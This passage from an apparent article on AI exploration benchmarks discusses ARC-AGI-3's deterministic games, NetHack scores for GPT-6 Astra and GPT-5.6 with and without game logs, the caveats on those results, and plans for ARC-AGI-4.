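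Determinism alone removes much of the difficulty. In a deterministic game, a player can find out whether a key matters by trying a door once with it and once without it, if everything else is the same. If chance plays a part, the player needs many attempts. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so they contain no noisy televisions and don't test whether a system can tell an unexplored possibility from a random one. They do test whether a system can add new states when the old ones can't explain what happened, as GPT-5.5 did when it added the switch in m0r0.

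NetHack, an old dungeon game, is a harder test in several of these respects. The game generates each dungeon at random, a single playthrough can last more than 10,000 actions, and death is permanent. The usual score estimates how often a human player who got equally far would go on to win. Fox and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra's best score in five games on a public leaderboard was 20.6%. The leaderboard's standard harness gives the model only the last 16 observations and no tools, so poor memory may again explain part of the gap.

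Fox and colleagues then let GPT-5.6 play five games in a row. Its best score in each series averaged 24.5% with a log of all the earlier games and 13.5% without one. The log gave only a modest advantage in the first game, so most of the benefit came from learning from earlier deaths. But all five games in a series used the same random seed, so the agent may partly have been remembering a dungeon it had already seen. Models have also probably read a lot about NetHack, so these scores reflect the difficulty of surviving for a long time as well as the difficulty of exploring.

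There is therefore good evidence that the best systems can enter a small deterministic world, work out what its actions do and what its goal is, and plan new routes through it with less trial and error than most people need. This is already a large change from the spring. The evidence doesn't yet cover worlds where results are noisy, mistakes are permanent, or the important action isn't among the listed options.

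The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require inventing a new idea, not just applying known ones. Scoring it may be harder than scoring a game, where the software can detect that the player has won. It is often hard to judge how new a proof's main idea is, even when the proof is known to be correct.
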